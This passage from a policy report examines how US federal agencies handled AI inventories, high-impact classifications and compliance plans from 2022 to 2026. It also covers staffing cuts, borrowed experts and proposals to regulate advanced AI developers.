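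Uses can also disappear from the inventories without explanation. The Justice Department's 2023 inventory showed that the FBI was using Amazon Rekognition, an image analysis service, but FedScoop reported that the entry was missing in 2024. Readers can't tell from the inventories whether the FBI stopped using it.

### Reclassified uses and missing answers

The newer inventories also identify which uses could do the most harm. The Biden administration used two labels, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting." In April 2025 the Trump administration merged them into one, "high-impact," as Langevin (2026) explains in *Who Governs Government AI?* The label applies when an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies must assess the system's impact, test it before use, monitor it, train its operators and offer people a way to appeal.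 They had until early April 2026 to document these safeguards or stop using the system, according to Biometric Update's *FBI's AI biometrics boom is accelerating but paperwork isn't keeping up*.

Each agency decides which of its AI uses are high-impact, and it has to answer most of the questions about safeguards only for those uses. To study how agencies had used this discretion, Das and colleagues first had to work out which entries in the 2024 and 2025 inventories described the same system, because the inventories have no permanent identifiers. They matched identical names and codes, used a program to find other possible pairs, and checked the likeliest ones by hand. They found 1,332 uses that appeared in both years.

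Of these, 272 had been rights- or safety-impacting in 2024, and 44 of them (16 percent) were no longer in the top category a year later. Agencies moved 16 to a class for uses that they had presumed to be high-impact but decided were not, which requires a written reason. They moved the other 28 to "not high-impact," which requires no reason, and gave none for 18 of them. The new definition may account for some of the changes, though it describes the same kinds of effects as the old ones.

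Many of the reasons that agencies were required to give were perfunctory. The Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries in the "presumed" class, and it only restates the definition. CBP also used this class for facial matching at airline check-in, on the grounds that travelers can decline it. CBP had begun to list at least one facial recognition use, but in a class exempt from the questions about safeguards. Agencies also disagreed about the same tool. The Bureau of Prisons did not consider PATTERN, which scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, to be high-impact, while the Office of Justice Programs did.

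Some answers disappeared even when the question still applied. Das and colleagues checked this by looking only at uses that had to answer in both years:

| Question | Uses compared | Answer added in 2025 | Answer lost in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How the agency obtained the system | 548 | 116 | 5 |
| What data it uses | 548 | 140 | 46 |
| Whether it involves personal information | 485 | 102 | 90 |
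| Whether it has a security authorization | 548 | 110 | 89 |

Agencies added more answers to these questions than they removed, but two departments account for most of the additions and removals. Justice answered many questions in 2025 that it had left blank in 2024, while Veterans Affairs left blank many that it had previously answered. In 2024, Veterans Affairs disclosed that its Care Assessment Needs Score used patients' diagnoses, medications and social history, as well as their race or ethnicity, sex and age. The 2025 entry left those fields blank, with no indication that the system had changed.

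The content of answers also changed. Homeland Security's Hurricane Score helped staff decide how strict the requirements on a person should be. In 2024 the department listed false positives and bias as risks and described a process for contesting the result. In 2025 it mentioned only false positives as a risk and said the law ruled out an appeal. It retired the system in a July 2026 update.

The comparison relies on OMB's files as they stood in April 2026, so it misses later changes such as that update. Veterans Affairs also revised its inventory after the April deadline. It completed the answers about safeguards for most of its uses and moved the rest into categories that did not require them. Some blanks in OMB's combined file were therefore only late answers, but readers could not have known which.

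Following a system through other public records is no easier. Lurie and colleagues (2026), whose work Das and colleagues summarize, compared the inventories with two older kinds of disclosure, notices about government databases of personal records and the requests for approval that agencies file before collecting information from the public. The records were hard to connect, again because they lacked permanent identifiers, and also because agencies differed in how finely they divided up their systems.

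No instructions for the 2026 inventories seem to be public yet. OMB may still have issued them, because the previous instructions circulated inside the government before FedScoop obtained a copy. Those instructions set a publication deadline of December 2, 2025, but a government shutdown delayed the process and the combined file came out only in April 2026. In September 2026, the inspector general of the SBA, one of the agencies with no inventory in 2022, called for better classification of the agency's high-impact uses and a board to govern its AI, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

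## Why agencies fell short, and what later evidence shows

Lawrence and colleagues attribute the missing plans and inventories to agencies having too little technical expertise, too few staff and no senior leaders committed to the work. They think vague rules made the problem worse by adding to that work, since each agency had to decide whether the rules applied to it and which of its systems counted as AI.

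### The case for weak capacity

The argument draws on older explanations of why agencies don't do what they are told. The political scientists John Huber and Nolan McCarty argued that a president gains little from threatening an agency that can't carry out an order. The economist Avinash Dixit studied agencies with many tasks and many overseers, which have good reason to neglect any duty that nobody enforces. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that agencies care most about their own "turf," so an order about something far from their core work can seem unimportant.

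Huber and McCarty's explanation is about ability, but Dixit's and Wilson's are about motivation. A well-staffed agency might still skip its inventory because nobody would punish it, or because its managers thought AI was someone else's responsibility. Lawrence, Cui and Ho treat all of this work as support for their conclusion because their idea of capacity includes committed leadership. Such a broad idea of capacity makes their claim easier to defend but less useful, since an agency that lacks money needs a different remedy from one that lacks motivation.

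Other research they cite gives the argument some support. Bolton, Potter and Thrower examined 22,000 regulations that went through the White House's regulatory review office and found that vacant leadership posts, thin staffing and heavy workloads held back the president's priority rules. Research on front-line officials suggests that policies fail more often because officials lack the means to carry them out than because they object. AI expertise was especially scarce. By one estimate, 60 percent of new PhDs in machine learning went into industry in 2020, and less than 2 percent went into government.

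The three recommendations follow from this diagnosis. Orders to the whole government should state which agencies and sub-agencies must comply, which AI they cover, and what it means when an agency doesn't respond. If "bureaucratic capacity is to blame," Congress should pay for technical expertise. Senior officials in the White House and the agencies should take charge of the work and use it to plan for AI.

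### Other explanations

Lawrence, Cui and Ho did not measure agencies' capacity. They counted missing documents, but did not check whether the agencies missing them were the ones with fewer staff, smaller budgets or less expertise.

Some of the evidence doesn't fit their explanation well. The Department of Energy runs national laboratories with plenty of AI researchers, yet it wrote "None" throughout its Agency AI Plan. The CFO Act agencies that had no inventory in November 2022 had all responded by the following summer, probably too soon for new money or hiring to have made much difference. When GAO asked four departments why they had no Agency AI Plan, only the Interior Department blamed a lack of resources.

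Lawrence, Cui and Ho acknowledge other possible explanations, including that officials put less effort into an order they expect the next president to drop. Trump signed the Trustworthy AI Order after losing the 2020 election, and the study could confirm implementation of only 13 percent of its requirements. The figure was 39 percent for the AI Leadership Order, which he signed with almost two years of his term left. But the AI in Government Act, a statute that no president can revoke, had the highest rate of recorded failure. President Biden also left both orders in force, so by late 2022 agencies had seen them survive a change of administration.

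Agencies may also do more when AI is central to their mission or budget. Lawrence, Cui and Ho suggest that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's long inventory may have helped it show the public why it needed more money for AI, which it later received. HHS's detailed plan also fits this explanation, because the Food and Drug Administration was already regulating medical devices that use AI.

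Agencies may also miss deadlines just as often in other fields. Lawrence, Cui and Ho know of few comparable studies, and reply that the shortfall matters anyway because AI is so consequential. That is a fair reason to care about the shortfall, but it doesn't show what caused it. If agencies are equally late with reports that need no technical knowledge, hiring AI experts won't fix the problem.

### The Compliance Plans of 2024

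A partial test of these explanations came in 2024. That March, under Biden's executive order on AI, OMB issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a memorandum known as M-24-10. It gave each agency 60 days to name a chief AI officer and 180 days to publish either a compliance plan or a written statement that it did not use covered AI and did not expect to. OMB supplied a template and specified a standard web address.

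As of October 20, 2024, less than four weeks after the deadline, Wang and colleagues found plans or statements from 30 of 35 large agencies (86 percent): all 24 CFO Act agencies and 6 of the 11 other agencies with at least 1,000 employees. They contrast this with the 12 percent of agencies that had published an Agency AI Plan by late 2022.

The two groups of agencies aren't directly comparable, because the 2022 count included many independent regulators, some of them tiny. A fairer comparison uses only CFO Act agencies. Of the 19 in the 2022 sample, 5 (26 percent) had published an Agency AI Plan, while all 24 published a Compliance Plan in 2024. That is still a very large improvement, especially since the 2022 search took place 18 months after the deadline. But the Compliance Plan was probably easier to write, because it required an agency to describe how it would manage its own AI, while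 an Agency AI Plan required it to work out its legal powers over other people's AI.

Results were much weaker among the smaller agencies. Only 55 of the 266 agencies and sub-agencies (21 percent) had published a plan or statement. Many sub-agencies relied on their parent agency's plan, and counting those sub-agencies together with their parents raises the share to 55 of 86 (64 percent). OMB had not specified whether sub-agencies needed their own plans, so agencies still faced one of the ambiguities that Lawrence, Cui and Ho had criticized.

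Wang and colleagues could identify chief AI officers at 80 of the 266 agencies. Of these, 71 (89 percent) held another post, most often chief information officer. Some agencies said this was practical given the short deadlines and tight budgets, and that an insider already knew the agency's systems. But officers at larger agencies saw advantages in a full-time role. Only the Justice Department had brought in someone from outside government, a professor of computer science and public affairs. One officer felt that even the government's council of chief AI officers had too little knowledge of AI.

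There was little new money either. Wang and colleagues report that 65 percent of agencies did not specifically request funding for AI in their 2025 budget documents, but that figure counts only the 172 of 266 agencies that did not discuss AI activities at all. Another 34 mentioned AI without giving it a separate budget line, which brings the share with no distinct request to 77 percent. Outside the Defense Department, the average request for a chief AI officer's operations was $270,000, enough for one or two specialists. Some agencies may have paid for the work out of general technology budgets.

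GAO published an even better result in September 2024, finding that agencies had fully carried out all 13 of the requirements it examined from Biden's order. But the order contained more than 100 requirements, and GAO had chosen ones with clear deliverables and deadlines no later than March 2024. Some were easy to meet, such as the requirement that OPM "consider" a special type of appointment for AI staff. Nearly all of the 13 also fell to a few central offices, including OMB, OPM and the General Services Administration, so the result is weak evidence of how ordinary agencies performed.

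OMB and OPM, which between them had missed three deadlines in the AI in Government Act, were now meeting a series of new ones. Biden's order had created a White House AI Council to coordinate the work and see that agencies did it on time. This suggests that, at least for memoranda and plans, the earlier problem had more to do with attention and instructions than with money. It is unclear how much of the change came from leadership and how much from clearer rules, because both improved at once. AI had also become far more prominent after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022.

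Resources seem to matter more for what agencies do after publishing a plan. Of the 42 agencies with Compliance Plans, 28 identified barriers to the responsible use of AI, commonly citing money, skills, computing infrastructure and data. The Commerce Department called AI governance a "broadly unfunded" requirement. Only 14 of the 42 plans described safeguards for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), and 9 explained how the agency was implementing them. After interviewing chief AI officers, Wang and colleagues warned of "compliance theater," in which agencies follow the rules on paper without anyone leading the work.

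### What survived the change of president

Every CFO Act agency published a 2024 Compliance Plan, even though the plans were due six weeks before a presidential election, under an order that Trump revoked the following January. This suggests that officials don't always ignore policies that might not last.

Agencies still had to publish the plans after the order ended. On April 3, 2025, OMB's director, Russell Vought, replaced M-24-10 with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a new memorandum known as M-25-21. Vought put more emphasis on adopting AI quickly and told agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements." But he kept the chief AI officers, governance boards, inventories and Compliance Plans, and agencies must now update the plans every two years until 2036. The AI in Government Act required both the memorandum and the plans,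 so he could not have dropped them entirely. He also required the large agencies to publish AI strategies.

M-25-21 also fixes some of the ambiguity that Lawrence, Cui and Ho complained about. It cites a legal definition of "agency," explicitly includes independent regulators, and, like M-24-10, requires agencies without AI to say so in writing. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) describes the continuity between the two memoranda as more striking than the changes. One change moved the deadline for safeguards on the riskiest uses from December 2024 to April 2026.

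The new plans were due on September 30, 2025. In *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump*, FedScoop reported finding about 20 plans. It could find neither a plan nor a strategy from nine CFO Act agencies, and two others had published only a strategy. That leaves at most 13 of the 24 with a Compliance Plan, compared with all 24 a year earlier. A government shutdown began the day after the deadline, and some of the missing agencies said they would publish later. Officials had little reason to think these instructions would soon disappear, because the sitting president's budget office had issued them less than six months before and they had statutory backing. Doubts about whether the instructions would last therefore do not explain why all 24 agencies published plans in 2024 or why fewer did in 2025.

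Agencies mostly named the same barriers as before: poor data, inadequate computing infrastructure, a lack of AI skills and limited resources. The Department of Energy repeated its 2024 complaints almost word for word. The Interior Department wrote that the various meanings of "AI" had caused "skepticism and confusion," so clearer definitions from OMB had not solved the problem inside agencies.

In a White House (2025) announcement of the Trump administration's new policies, Greg Barbaccia of the federal chief information officer's office instead blamed slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes." If he is right, agencies may need fewer rules rather than more staff. The Compliance Plans offer some support for this, since several agencies were waiting for security approval of cloud services. Brookings also lists procurement and a risk-averse culture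 as obstacles to adoption, but it adds shortages of staff and money.

However, Barbaccia was explaining why agencies were slow to use AI, while Lawrence, Cui and Ho were explaining why they failed to plan for its use and disclose it. An agency can adopt AI faster without getting better at planning or disclosure. It can buy a chatbot for all its employees in one contract, but it needs people with time and expertise to test each high-impact system. Agencies also have many rules to follow. In July 2025, GAO counted 94 AI requirements with government-wide effects and ten oversight and advisory groups. This resembles the situation Dixit described, in which an agency with many tasks and many masters neglects some of its duties.

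### Staff cuts and borrowed experts

In 2025 the government lost much of the capacity that Lawrence, Cui and Ho had wanted Congress to build. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) describes how agencies offered incentives to resign, laid people off, dismissed probationary employees and restricted hiring. Staffing fell by more than 10 percent at 18 of the 22 large agencies GAO counted. Nearly 20,000 technology, data and telecommunications employees left under pressure, according to Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026).

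The IRS, which had no AI inventory in 2022, lost about 40 percent of its information technology staff. CDO Magazine's *GAO Warns IRS Lacks AI Talent and Strategy Amid Staff Cuts* (2026) reports that the losses included 63 people from the agency's research and analytics unit, and that the IRS had no strategy for filling the gaps in its AI skills. OPM had still not created the AI job series it was supposed to create for the government. Its inspector general named staff cuts as one of its main management challenges for 2026, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. OPM's budget proposal calls for more AI to help make up for the lost workers.

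The deadline for safeguards on high-impact AI was April 3, 2026. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and described the answers in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. FedScoop reported that Labor, NASA, Veterans Affairs, State, the General Services Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency were among those that had met the requirements. Others had reclassified some uses or still had work to do, and a few seemed to have missed the deadline entirely. Homeland Security and Justice were among those lagging.

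This pattern fits the idea that capacity matters, but it isn't strong evidence. Some agencies that met the deadline had almost certainly lost many staff too, and nobody seems to have compared the losses at each agency with its record on AI. The clearest link comes from an information technology official at the Agriculture Department, who said in October 2026 that cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop, meaning a person who checks what an AI system does (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, expects agencies with less money to have the most trouble building safeguards, including some whose AI most affects poor people.

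*Governing by Assignment* (Cui, Ho and colleagues, 2024) later examined one way that agencies cope with a lack of experts. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets agencies borrow people from universities, nonprofits and other governments. These borrowed staff, who remain employees of their home institutions, filled nearly one in eight full-time positions at the National Science Foundation in 2022. Others analyzed audit data for the IRS as data scientists, and the director of the White House's National AI Initiative Office was on such an assignment under Biden.

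This is more direct evidence of a staffing shortage than a missing inventory is. Cui and colleagues also quote White House officials who called the workforce one of the biggest barriers to carrying out Biden's AI order. But borrowed experts make an agency's capacity harder to measure, because they may not appear among its permanent employees, and the agency may lose their expertise when their assignments end. Cui and colleagues argue that borrowed experts can't fundamentally change the federal workforce, but are far better than having nobody to do the work.

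Outside employers often pay the borrowed staff, which can create conflicts of interest. In 2023 Senator Chuck Grassley began a review of the practice after Politico reported that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was helping to fund dozens of jobs in the Biden administration. Such conflicts would be more serious at an agency that regulated AI companies, because many people with the right expertise have ties to the industry.

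### From managing its own AI to regulating developers

Lawrence, Cui and Ho open their paper by asking, "Can government govern AI?" Their evidence covers only part of that question, because the three laws mainly tell the government how to fund research, train staff and manage its own AI. Only the Agency AI Plans deal directly with regulating private companies, and they show only whether agencies could describe their powers, not whether they could use them. The evidence from 2024 and 2025 is even less relevant to regulating companies, because Vought excluded rules for AI outside government from M-25-21 and referred agencies instead to the 2020 memorandum that the Agency AI Plans were meant to follow.

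Members of Congress are now proposing much more demanding measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three proposals, none yet law, that would each create a regulator of advanced AI within the Commerce Department. The government would evaluate powerful models and could block dangerous ones. One proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies.

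Lawrence, Cui and Ho found no Agency AI Plan from the Commerce Department, which later told GAO that it had no authority to regulate AI. But its standards institute, NIST, was one of the few bodies to produce a substantial document under the AI Leadership Order. A new regulator would avoid some of the problems agencies had in 2022 because AI would be its main job, the law would name it as the responsible body, and it could have its own budget. The Food and Drug Administration's work on medical devices suggests that agencies do better when AI falls within what they already regulate.

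Lack of expertise would be a bigger problem for a regulator of advanced AI than it was for agencies preparing the plans and inventories. A competent official with a template can write a Compliance Plan, but evaluating an advanced model takes people whom AI companies also want to hire. The regulator would also depend on those companies for much of its information. Lawrence, Cui and Ho point out that developers know far more about their systems than policymakers do. Whether agencies completed their inventories doesn't show how well the government would handle that disadvantage.

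The White House currently prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. In September 2026, it announced an executive order and an industry accord on "super intelligence," and the vice president praised this approach (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A month earlier, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) described a new federal process that could influence how companies develop advanced AI. Many of its details were confidential, so outsiders could not check them as Lawrence, Cui and Ho had checked the earlier laws.
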